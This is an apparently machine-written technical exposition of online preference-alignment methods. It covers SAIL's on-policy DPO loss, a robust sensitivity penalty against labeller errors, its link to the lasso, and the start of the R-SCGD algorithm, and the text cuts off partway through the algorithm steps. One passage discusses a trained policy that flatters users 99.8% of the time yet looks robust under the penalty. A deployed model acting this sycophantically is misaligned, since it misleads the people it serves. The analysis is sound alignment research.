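SAIL (Self-Improving Efficient Online Alignment), a method by Ding and colleagues, uses a training objective that accounts for the policy's influence on its own training data. Its derivation assumes that the labels come from the ideal oracle, so it does not allow for misspecification. Li and colleagues start from the same objective and make it robust.

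### Fitting a reward to its own policy's responses

Earlier online methods repeat the two steps of RLHF, fitting each new reward model to comparisons of the current policy's responses. Each fit treats the responses as fixed data, although they come from a policy that depends on the previous reward. Ding and colleagues argue that this neglect leads to worse alignment. They write the dependence into a *two-level* (or bilevel) problem:

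$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi_r,\; (y_w,y_l)\sim P}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To evaluate a candidate reward r, one would find its optimal policy π_r, sample pairs of responses from that policy, have the oracle label them, and check how well r predicts the labels.

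The formulation comes from robotics. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that existing methods did not account for how the policy influences the data used to align it. They tested a two-level method on simulated control tasks and proved that it converges at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of iterations.

Two-level problems are expensive because a small change in the reward shifts the optimal policy, and the gradient has to include that shift. Let φ be the parameters of the reward and θ those of the policy, with f for the upper loss and g for the lower objective. Differentiating the condition that θ is optimal for φ gives

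$$\frac{df}{d\varphi} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\varphi} - \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\varphi\,\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each policy parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. *PARL* uses an approximation, and Ding and colleagues warn that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad.

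### From two levels to one

The reward–policy equivalence removes the inner problem, because developers can search over policies directly and read off the reward that each one implies. As in DPO, substituting it into the loss leaves only the log-ratio score:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta,\; (y_w,y_l)\sim P}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

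This is the DPO loss, except that the responses now come from π_θ, the policy under training. The reduction also improves the theoretical guarantees. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a bound of about 1/ε³ samples for general two-level problems of this kind, where ε is the allowed error in a measure of how far training is from a stationary point. They prove a bound of 1/ε² for the single-level loss.

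Because θ appears in both the sampling and the loss, the gradient has two terms. With ℓ for the loss on a pair, −log σ(βh), the product rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{SAIL}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient on fresh samples, which improves the policy's predictions of the labels. The second, the *sampling term*, changes which pairs the policy generates. The loss is always positive, so a descent step on this term lowers the probability of both responses in a sampled pair, and by more when the loss is larger. Since probabilities sum to one, the policy shifts towards pairs with a smaller loss. Ding and colleagues interpret this as exploration, because the loss is small when the two responses differ clearly in implied reward.

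### Two responses and a perfect labeller

A minimal example shows how the sampling term can affect training. Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the ideal oracle prefers the first with probability p = 0.7. The labeller is perfect, labels are unlimited, and β = 0.1. Let θ now be a single number, the log-odds of the better response, so the policy chooses that response with probability σ(θ). The log-ratio score of the better response against the worse one is also θ.

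Two independent draws from the policy differ with probability 2σ(θ)σ(−θ). If they are identical, the score is zero and the loss is log 2, whatever the label. If they differ, the average loss is

$$D(\theta) = -0.7\log\sigma(0.1\,\theta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-0.1\,\theta),$$

so the on-policy loss is

$$L(\theta) = \log 2 - 2\,\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta)\,\big(\log 2 - D(\theta)\big).$$

| θ | Probability of better response | Share of pairs that differ | Loss on differing pairs | On-policy loss |
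|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.6668 | 0.6850 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.6330 | 0.6910 |
| 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.0004 | 0.6109 | 0.6931 |

The on-policy loss is lowest near θ = 1.45, where the policy produces the better response 81% of the time. Preference training is supposed to reach the KL-regularized optimum, θ = 10 log(0.7/0.3) = 8.47, where the policy produces the better response 99.98% of the time. At that optimum, the policy predicts the labels on pairs of different responses as well as possible, but it hardly ever generates such a pair, so its on-policy loss is almost the same as before training. At the minimum of the on-policy loss, the policy has gained only 68% of the available improvement in KL-regularized reward.

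The gap arises because each candidate reward is tested on a different set of pairs, so a reward can score well by inducing a policy whose pairs are easy to predict. If the set of pairs were fixed, the true preference probabilities would give the lowest possible average loss. The reduction to one level is exact in this example, so it does not cause the gap.

The strength of the oracle's preference has surprisingly little effect on the result. With p = 0.55, the minimum is at θ = 1.15 and the policy chooses the better response 76% of the time. With p = 0.9, the minimum is at θ = 1.50 and the policy chooses the better response 82% of the time. The corresponding KL-regularized optima are at θ = 2.01 and θ = 21.97.

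If developers drop the sampling term and treat each batch as fixed data, training stops only at θ = 8.47, where D(θ) is lowest, so the sampling term causes the whole discrepancy. The last part of training is still difficult without it, because at θ = 8.47 only about one pair in 2,400 contains two different responses, and nearly all the labels are wasted.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. In its example, one response comes from a fixed model and the other from the model in training, and the exact preference probabilities are available. Even so, online DPO loss need not rank models in the same order as win rate. The paper's explanation is that the policy's implied preferences equal the true ones only when the policy has already reached the target.

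### How SAIL runs in practice

Ding and colleagues filled most of each batch with ordinary DPO comparisons from a fixed dataset, so they never trained on the full on-policy loss. In the variants that generate new responses, they kept the share of new pairs at 0.3 or less, mainly to limit training time, and multiplied the added gradient terms by 0.2 or 0.3.

In the two-response example, this mixture removes almost all of the error. If 70% of the pairs come from the reference policy and 30% from the current one, the minimum moves to θ = 8.46, even with the sampling term at full strength. Pairs from the reference policy continue to include both responses however concentrated the trained policy becomes. With 90% on-policy pairs, training that starts from the reference policy stops at 1.60. Scaling down the sampling term helps less than mixing. With only on-policy pairs and a coefficient of 0.3,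 the minimum is at 2.90. The mixture works well here because the fixed data contain plenty of correctly labelled comparisons between the two responses. Mixing offers less protection when the dataset lacks the relevant comparisons, which is the usual reason for training online.

The demonstration code in the appendix of Ding and colleagues' paper does not match their formula for the sampling term. The code divides the term by the response's log-probability, which is negative, so the division reverses the term's direction. For a response with log-probability −200, it also makes the term 200 times smaller. Gradient descent then slightly raises the probability of both sampled responses instead of lowering it. If the experiments used this code, their results provide little evidence about the term in the derivation.

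### When the model labels its own responses

Ding and colleagues also train SAIL online without an oracle, by drawing some of the labels from the policy's implied preference probability, σ(βh). The variants differ in where the added responses and labels come from, and their names show the source of the prompt, the responses and the preference, with D for dataset, P for policy and R for reward model.

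| Variant | Responses | Labels | Share of added pairs | Win-rate gain over DPO (points) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-DDP | Dataset | The policy itself | 0.4 | 3.9 | 12% |
| SAIL-DPP | Policy | The policy itself | 0.3 | 11.6 | 86% |
| SAIL-DPR | Policy | Reward model | 0.3 | 11.4 | 189% |

The last three columns give the best settings and results for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

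Self-labelling replaces the preference oracle with the model's own judgement, so it adds no information about which response is better. When the policy labels a pair with probability q = σ(βh), the average loss is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The ordinary DPO gradient averages to zero over these labels. The remaining term arises because the label probabilities also depend on the policy, and it pushes q towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This makes the model more certain of the ranking it already has. If it learned that ranking from a biased dataset, self-labelling strengthens the bias.

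Self-labels are also random at first, because the policy starts equal to the reference policy and q is therefore one half for every pair. With a share of 0.4, SAIL-DDP reverses about one in five dataset labels at the start of training. Ding and colleagues suggest that this variant works like data augmentation.

The pointwise uncertainty set of Li and colleagues must be centred on a fixed nominal oracle. The self-labelling variants do not suit it well, because a model that labels its own responses is an oracle that changes with every update. Li and colleagues therefore use the form of SAIL in which an external oracle supplies the labels.

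### The 2024 experiments

Ding and colleagues first compared the variants by training Qwen1.5-0.5B on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The results in the table come from a search over mixture shares and gradient coefficients. For SAIL-DPP, a share of fresh pairs above 0.3 or a coefficient above 0.4 could make training unstable and reduce performance.

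They then used the chosen settings to train two larger models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. They also tested the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored answers out of 10.

| Method | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
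| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

The two variants that generate new responses beat DPO on win rate by 8 to 13 points. SAIL-DDP, which generates none, fell below DPO on Llama-3. This suggests that the new responses matter more than the self-labels. SAIL-DPR also scored by far the highest on a reward model, but the same model had labelled SAIL-DPR's training pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of better responses.

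Ding and colleagues mainly compared SAIL with offline DPO. They left out iterative DPO as too expensive, so their results do not separate the benefit of fresh responses from that of the extra gradient terms. The gains were smaller when Wu and colleagues trained the same three models in 2026. On UltraFeedback, again with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-3 won 23% of its comparisons when trained with SAIL and 22% when trained with DPO, while Phi-3 won 15% and 11%. The two papers' win rates are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues counted ties separately and had many of them, including 60% for Phi-3 trained with SAIL.

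### What later methods changed

Wu and colleagues kept the on-policy loss and added a penalty, γ times KL(π_ref ‖ π), to make it easier to optimize. With the penalty, the win rate rose to 34% for Llama-3 and 30% for Phi-3. Their explanation is that the original loss has favourable curvature only near the reference policy, within a distance B such that βB is below about 0.174, and that a strong enough penalty extends this curvature to the whole region where training takes place.

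The two-response example contradicts the first part of that explanation. If the responses have features +1 and −1, the stated region covers values of θ from −3.48 to 3.48. The on-policy losses at θ = 0, −1 and −2 are 0.693, 0.702 and 0.703. The middle value is above the average of the other two, 0.698, so the loss is not convex even well inside the region. The penalty also moves the minimum further from the KL-regularized optimum. With γ = 0.1, one of the values that Wu and colleagues tested, the minimum falls from 1.45 to 0.35, and the policy chooses the better response only 59% of the time. A better training target therefore does not explain the higher win rates in this example, though they may well be real.

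Most later online methods leave out the sampling term. They draw a batch from the current policy, treat it as fixed, and apply the standard DPO loss. Kim and colleagues analysed this procedure and proved that it converges quickly to the KL-regularized optimum. In the two-response example, fitting a single large batch from the reference policy already gives θ = 8.47.

Lanchantin and colleagues also used the standard loss, and their fully online runs trained only on fresh responses, far beyond SAIL's limit of 0.3. For instruction following, they sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest, which makes uninformative pairs less common. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with its group's average, scoring 7.9 points higher on AlpacaEval and 0.6 points higher on Math500.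 However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns, citing work from 2024 and 2025, that too much on-policy data can destabilize DPO and sharply reduce performance.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that when both responses are drawn from the current policy, the DPO gradient, even without the sampling term, generally points in a different direction from the gradient of the KL-regularized reward. The DPO gradient depends on the gap between two preference probabilities, while the gradient of the KL-regularized reward depends on the gap between two reward differences. The sigmoid compresses large reward differences, so the two gradients weight the pairs differently.

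They fix this by changing how the pairs are sampled. Half of the pairs still come from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy moved slightly further from the reference policy, and the other from a version moved slightly back towards it. This makes the two gradients agree up to a second-order error. The method needs about 1.5 times as much computation to generate each pair, but no extra labels.

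Feng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1 and a reward model as the labeller. In online training, it gave an average reward of −4.88 and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 15.42, compared with −4.96 and 21.50 for ordinary on-policy sampling. The main benefit was that the model stayed closer to the reference policy for about the same reward. The reward model that supplied the labels also measured the reward, so the experiment does not test what happens when the labeller is wrong.

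Li and colleagues keep the full SAIL loss, including the policy's influence on its own data, and add a sensitivity penalty. Their guarantees therefore concern a loss whose minimum can lie far from the KL-regularized optimum even when the labeller makes no errors. In their experiment, ordinary SAIL training ends with a loss of 0.6923 under the ideal oracle, only 0.0008 below log 2. The two-response example shows that a loss this close to log 2 can occur when the policy has barely moved or when it has almost stopped producing pairs that differ.

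## From the worst-case labeller to a sensitivity penalty

In principle, worst-case training requires two searches. For every candidate policy, developers would have to find the most damaging labeller in the uncertainty set before they could compare that policy with others. Li and colleagues show that the inner search has an exact answer for the pointwise set. The worst-case loss is the SAIL loss under the central oracle plus a multiple of the *sensitivity penalty*,

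$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1,y_2\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,|h_\pi(x,y_1,y_2)|\,\big],$$

which is the average absolute log-ratio score over pairs of the policy's own responses.

### The decomposition

Take a single comparison, and let ℓ₁ be the loss if the labeller picks the first response and ℓ₀ the loss if the labeller picks the second:

$$\ell_1 = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad \ell_0 = -\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

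If the labeller picks the first response with probability p, the average loss is

$$p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0 = \ell_0 + p\,(\ell_1-\ell_0).$$

For a fixed policy, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are constants, so the average loss is linear in p and is highest at one end of the interval from p₀ − ρ to p₀ + ρ. The adversary chooses the upper end if ℓ₁ is larger and the lower end if ℓ₀ is larger. In both cases the loss exceeds its value at p₀ by ρ|ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|.

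The gap between the two losses has a simple form, because σ(t)/σ(−t) = eᵗ:

$$\ell_1-\ell_0 = \log\frac{\sigma(-\beta h)}{\sigma(\beta h)} = -\beta h.$$

The worst labeller therefore adds exactly ρβ|h| to the loss on this comparison. The pointwise set lets the adversary choose an error for each comparison separately, so the worst average loss is the average of the worst losses:

$$L_\rho(\pi) = L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}(\pi) + \rho\beta\, R(\pi).$$

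The earlier pair has a score of 1.39, so with β = 0.1 its two possible losses are 0.626 and 0.765. If the central probability is 0.70, the average loss is 0.668. With ρ = 0.075, the worst labeller prefers the first response with probability 0.625, which raises the average loss to 0.678. The increase of 0.010 is 0.075 × 0.1 × 1.39.

The worst-case labeller subtracts ρ from the preference probability of whichever response the policy has promoted, however slightly the policy has promoted it. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the score and the labeller's error, so the preferences are consistent between the two orders. The only exception is a score of zero, where the tie-breaking rule in Li and colleagues' proof selects the upper end of the allowed range in both orders, and the two probabilities sum to more than one. This is harmless because every labeller causes the same loss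 at a score of zero, so the worst-case labeller can keep p₀ there.

### What the derivation assumes

Li and colleagues state the theorem for log-linear policies, but no step so far has used that assumption. In an appendix, they confirm that the decomposition holds for any policy whose probability ratios with the reference policy are well defined. Log-linearity gives the score a convenient form,

$$h_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) = (\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot d, \qquad d = \psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2),$$

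where ψ(x, y) is the vector of features of a response and θ_ref the parameters of the reference policy. The convergence analysis relies on this form. For a transformer, the score is a complicated function of the parameters, and only the decomposition carries over.

The derivation does not require the central oracle to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs can come from any source as long as the adversary cannot change them. For offline DPO on a fixed dataset, the same argument gives a penalty of ρβ times the average |h| over the dataset. On-policy sampling matters because it makes the pairs in R depend on the policy.

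The margin condition ensures that the adversary can move the probability by the full radius in either direction. A central probability of 0.97 with a radius of 0.05 violates it. If the policy favours the first response, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.92 and the formula still holds. If the policy favours the second, the adversary can raise the probability only to 1, so the extra loss is 0.03β|h| instead of 0.05β|h|. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss when intervals are cut off at 0 and 1.

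The argument also extends to intervals that differ between comparisons, although Li and colleagues do not develop this. If each comparison has its own radius ρ(z), the penalty becomes β times the average of ρ(z)|h|. Developers could then use a small radius where the labeller is nearly certain and a larger one elsewhere. If they know the labeller favours long answers, they can allow a larger error in that direction than in the other, which would make the penalty heavier for policies that favour the longer answer.

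The penalty is exact only if the adversary can choose incoherent preferences. Suppose the central oracle is indifferent between A, B and C, and the policy ranks them in that order. The worst labeller prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, all with probability 0.5 + ρ. No Bradley–Terry labeller has these preferences, because the reward gap between C and A would have to be the sum of the other two. If developers considered only Bradley–Terry labellers possible, the penalty would overstate the worst case.

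### Fitting one preference

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see for one pair of responses that training keeps presenting, whatever the policy does. Let s = βh, and let p be the central probability. Training then minimizes

$$-p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s) + \rho\,|s|.$$

For positive s, the derivative is σ(s) − p + ρ, which is zero when σ(s) = p − ρ. This solution is positive only if p exceeds ½ + ρ. Negative scores give the mirror image. At s = 0 the absolute value has a kink, with a slope of −ρ on one side and ρ on the other, and the minimum stays there as long as p is within ρ of one half. The fitted score is therefore

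$$\beta h = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{p-\rho}{1-p+\rho} & \text{if } p > \tfrac12+\rho,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } |p-\tfrac12|\le\rho,\\[1mm] \log\dfrac{p+\rho}{1-p-\rho} & \text{if } p < \tfrac12-\rho. \end{cases}$$

This formula follows directly from Li and colleagues' formula but does not appear in their paper. The table applies it with ρ = 0.075. The last two columns assume β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one half.

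| Labeller's preference for first response | Fitted preference with penalty | βh without penalty | βh with penalty | Policy's probability of first response, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.201 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.405 | 0.100 | 98.3% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.847 | 0.511 | 99.98% | 99.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.825 | 2.197 | 1.551 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

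The penalty erases weak preferences but hardly changes the policy's behaviour on strong ones. With β = 0.1, even a fitted preference of 0.625 makes the policy choose the first response almost every time.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain the pattern more generally. In their game, a decision maker announces a probability distribution and incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. The true distribution can be any member of a known set. If the set is closed and convex, the announcement with the smallest worst-case loss is the member with the greatest entropy. For a binary label, this is the probability closest to one half. The penalized fit is therefore p − ρ when the whole interval lies above one half, and one half when the interval contains it. Grünwald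 and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should make decisions this way, and note that minimax methods have problems.

For p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.075, the penalty raises the loss under the central oracle by about as much as it lowers the loss under a labeller with a preference probability of 0.625. If the central oracle is right, the loss is 0.623 for the penalized fit and 0.611 for the ordinary fit. Under the 0.625 labeller, the penalized fit has a loss of 0.662 and the ordinary fit 0.674. If the error runs the other way and the right probability is 0.775, the penalized fit's loss is higher by 0.038.

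The penalty also differs from the debiased loss, which pushes fitted preferences away from one half. For the biased labeller who reports 0.45 instead of the ideal 0.55, the penalized loss with a radius of 0.10 fits 0.50, while the debiased loss fits a value below 0.45. At that radius, the penalty keeps the policy from learning the wrong ranking, but no radius could make it learn the right one.

### The lasso as a worst-case problem

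This behaviour is similar to that of the *lasso*, a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated and share a common scale, it shrinks every other coefficient towards zero by the same amount, a rule called soft thresholding. The sensitivity penalty instead subtracts a constant from the labeller's probability, which reduces the score more for strong preferences (by 0.65 at p = 0.90) than for moderate ones (by 0.34 at p = 0.70). If a labeller always picks the same response, ordinary DPO raises the score without limit, while the penalized loss stops raising it at σ(βh) = 1 − ρ, which gives βh = 2.51 when ρ = 0.075.

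The similarity has a common cause. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that the lasso is itself the solution to a worst-case problem. An adversary may disturb each column of the data matrix A by a vector of length at most cᵢ, and the analyst chooses coefficients b to minimize the length of the error in predicting a vector y. The worst-case error is

$$\|y-Ab\|_2 + \sum_i c_i\,|b_i|.$$

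The proof resembles that of Li and colleagues. The triangle inequality shows that no disturbance can do more damage than this, and pointing each column in the most harmful direction does exactly this much. The result also explains why some coefficients are zero. Essentially, a coefficient is nonzero when its feature helps under every allowed disturbance. Similarly, the score in the one-pair problem is nonzero when every labeller in the interval prefers the same response.

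Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also study adversaries with a joint limit on all the disturbances, and find that each kind of limit produces its own penalty. The same is true of limits on a labeller's errors. If developers bound the root-mean-square error in the preference probabilities by ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a penalty of ρβ times the root-mean-square score. If they bound the average absolute error by ρ, the adversary puts the whole error where the score is largest, and the penalty is ρβ times the largest |h|. Both expressions are upper bounds, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. A bound on the average absolute error would suit a judge that is right on most comparisons and badly wrong on a few, but it would also penalise any single large score much more heavily.

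### When the reference policy is stationary

With many comparisons and shared parameters, the penalty can prevent the policy from moving at all. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and takes a small step of length t in direction v. The score of each pair changes from 0 to t(d·v). The loss under the central oracle changes by −β(p − ½) times the new score, and the penalty adds ρβ times its absolute value. The step also changes which pairs the policy generates, but this has no first-order effect, because at the reference policy every pair has the same loss, log 2, and a score of zero. No direction reduces the loss to first order exactly when

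$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)(d\cdot v)\big] \le \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|d\cdot v|\,\big] \quad\text{for every direction } v,$$

where both averages run over pairs from the reference policy. Li and colleagues do not state this condition, which is a consequence of their formula. If the inequality is strict for every direction that changes the policy, the reference policy is a local minimum and gradient descent that starts there has no reason to leave.

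The constant β cancels because it multiplies both the pull of the labels and the penalty. Developers often reduce β to let a policy move further from its starting point, but this doesn't affect whether the policy starts moving under the robust loss. That depends only on ρ, the features and the labeller's preferences.

Dividing both sides by the average of |d·v| turns the left side into a weighted average of the labeller's margins, p − ½, counted as positive when the labeller favours the response that v promotes and as negative otherwise. The policy does not move if this average is at most ρ in every direction. If the labeller's preferences are all within ρ of ½, the condition always holds and the reference policy is a global minimum. This is because the uncertainty set then contains a labeller who is indifferent on every pair, and no policy can have a loss below log 2 against that labeller.

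Much stronger preferences can also satisfy the condition if they conflict. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, which raises the probability of long answers to every prompt. The labeller prefers the long answer with probability 0.80 on the half of prompts that ask for explanations, and with probability 0.30 on the half that ask for simple facts. The margins from one half are 0.30 and −0.20, both larger in size than 0.075, but their average is only 0.05, so a radius of 0.075 keeps the policy at the reference. Under fixed sampling, a policy with a separate parameter for each kind of prompt would learn both preferences, with fitted values of 0.725 and 0.375.

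Opposing margins cancel on the left of the inequality, while the absolute values on the right add up. Parameters are heavily shared in Li and colleagues' experiment, where seven parameters cover 66 distinct pairs of responses for every prompt. A large language model has far more parameters and can distinguish many more situations, so its critical radius is probably larger. How much larger is an open question, because the effective number of independent directions may be small early in training.

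The regression counterpart is the *generalized lasso*, which penalizes chosen combinations of the coefficients b instead of the coefficients themselves. Ali and Tibshirani (2018), in *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, write its objective as ½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖Db‖₁, where each row of the matrix D specifies one combination. In R, each pair's feature difference d plays the part of a row of D. At a solution, the coefficients satisfy

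$$X^{\mathsf T}(y-Xb) = \lambda D^{\mathsf T}\gamma,$$

where γᵢ is the sign of the i-th combination if that combination is non-zero, and any number from −1 to 1 if it is zero. At the reference policy every score is zero, so the corresponding condition is that some γ(z) between −1 and 1 satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)\,d\big] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma\, d], \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\rho\gamma-\tfrac12)\,d\big]=0.$$

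This is equivalent to the inequality holding for every direction v. The quantity p − ργ is the preference probability of a labeller in the uncertainty set, so the reference policy is stationary exactly when at least one labeller in that set would, on average, leave it unchanged. In the example of long answers, one such labeller has preference probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, both within 0.075 of the original values.

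A policy that leaves the reference may still treat some responses as equal. If it has a separate parameter for each response and the pairs are fixed, the penalty is a fused lasso, which is a weighted sum of absolute differences between parameters, here measured from their reference values. *Efficient Implementations of the Generalized Lasso Dual Path Algorithm* (2014) explains that many of the differences in a fused lasso are exactly zero at the solution, so the coefficients fall into groups with a common value.

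Suppose a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers A to B with probability 0.55, B to C with probability 0.80 and A to C with probability 0.83, and that training compares each pair equally often. With ρ = 0.075, the policy learns to prefer A to C and B to C with probability 0.74 each, and learns no preference between A and B.

### Why a small R can accompany a large change

The one-pair formula assumed fixed sampling. On-policy, the policy can also reduce the penalty by no longer generating pairs with large scores. Li and colleagues give an example with the same set-up as the earlier one with two responses. With θ again the log-odds of the first response, the penalty is

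$$R(\theta) = 2\,|\theta|\,\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta).$$

They use the example to show that R is not convex. Since R(0) = 0, a convex R could be at most ½R(2) = 0.210 at θ = 1, but R(1) is 0.393. The formula also implies that R rises to a maximum of 0.448 at θ = 1.54, where the policy chooses the first response 82% of the time, and then falls towards zero. At θ = 8.47, where the policy chooses the first response 99.98% of the time, R is 0.0035.

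The gradient shows why. For positive θ, the derivative of R is 2σ(θ)σ(−θ) multiplied by 1 − θ tanh(θ/2). When developers minimize R, the 1 pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the term −θ tanh(θ/2) pushes it towards producing only one response. The first term comes from the change in the score on pairs that differ, and the second from the change in how often such pairs occur. The second term is larger in magnitude when θ > 1.54.

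This means the result of gradient descent on the robust loss can depend on where it starts. Suppose the labeller prefers the first response with probability 0.55, β is 0.1 and the radius is 0.075. The reference policy is then a minimum, with a loss of log 2. As θ increases, the loss rises by about 0.002, peaks near θ = 2 and then declines towards log 2. Gradient descent stays at the reference if it starts there, but if it starts above θ = 2, it moves further away, towards always giving the first response.

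For stronger preferences, the penalty has much less effect with on-policy sampling than with fixed sampling, because SAIL's sampling term already keeps the policy far below the KL-regularized optimum. With p = 0.70, a radius of 0.075 moves the minimum of the SAIL loss from θ = 1.45 to 1.39, which lowers the probability of the better response from 81% to 80%. Under fixed sampling, the same radius moves the solution from θ = 8.47 to 5.11.

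Li and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded, convex set in which θ is at most a distance D from θ_ref. If no feature vector is longer than B, every score is at most 2DB in absolute value, so the policy cannot be fully deterministic. How much this helps depends on the size of the set. In the two-response example, if |θ| cannot exceed 1.54, R increases with |θ| throughout the permitted range, so a smaller R means a policy closer to the reference. If |θ| can reach 10, R can fall to 0.0009 at |θ| = 10.

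The same restriction keeps each response's probability at least e^(−2DB) times its reference probability, so R is at least e^(−4DB) times the average |h| over pairs from the reference policy. This last factor is 0.018 when DB = 1, which still gives some protection against a misleadingly small R, but only two billionths when DB = 5. The convergence theorem holds for any finite D, with constants that grow with D, so it does not require D to be small enough for R to measure distance.

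Mixing in fixed pairs is a more dependable remedy. The decomposition holds for any source of pairs, so the robust version of a mixed loss applies the same penalty to the mixture. If 70% of the pairs come from the reference policy, as when Ding and colleagues keep most of each batch fixed, the penalty in the two-response example is at least ρβ × 0.35|θ| and keeps growing as the policy becomes more deterministic. With p = 0.70, the minimum is at θ = 4.95, close to the fixed-sampling value of 5.11.

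### Comparison with a KL penalty

R and the KL divergence both summarize a(y) = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the amount by which the policy has raised the log-probability of response y. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the mean of a over the policy's responses. R is the average absolute difference in a between two of those responses, so it measures spread. If a policy always gives the same response y, a has no spread and R is zero, but the KL divergence is log(1/π_ref(y | x)), which is large when that response was rare under the reference policy.

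Li and colleagues use KL(π ‖ π_ref) as a comparison penalty in their experiments. Wu and colleagues added the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to the SAIL loss. The three penalties behave as follows in the two-response example.

| θ | Probability of first response | R | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.120 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.448 | 0.228 | 0.272 |
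| 4 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.603 | 1.325 |
| 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.004 | 0.691 | 3.544 |

Near the reference policy, R grows in proportion to |θ|, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π) grow in proportion to θ². Both divergences have zero slope at θ = 0, so even a very weak preference moves a KL-penalized policy slightly. Of the three penalties, only R can hold the policy exactly at the reference. Far from the reference, R returns to zero, KL(π ‖ π_ref) levels off at log 2, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) grows without limit.

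The weight on R is β times the largest labelling error that developers want to guard against, whereas the weight on a KL penalty has no such meaning. However, R responds only to errors that can still change the loss on the pairs the policy generates. In the earlier example of a flattering answer with a reference probability of 0.01, the policy trained with β = 0.1 flatters 99.8% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.6, but its R is only 0.04. The policy trained with β = 1 flatters 4% of the time and has a KL divergence of only 0.13, but its R is 0.46. Judged by R alone, the policy that almost always flatters would seem more robust.

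## The algorithm and its convergence guarantee

Li and colleagues minimize the robust loss with a form of stochastic gradient descent that they call Robust Stochastic Composite Gradient Descent (R-SCGD). They prove that R-SCGD approaches a *stationary point*, where no small change in the parameters lowers the loss to first order. The sensitivity penalty R complicates the proof because it is not convex and its slope jumps wherever the score of a pair changes sign.

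### One training step

Developers choose a starting point θ₀, a step size η, a batch size m and a number of steps T. Each step of the algorithm then does the following:

1. It samples m prompts and draws two responses to each, independently, from the current policy.
2. It asks the nominal oracle which response in each pair is better.
3. It estimates the gradients of the SAIL loss and of R from each pair, and averages the estimates over the batch.
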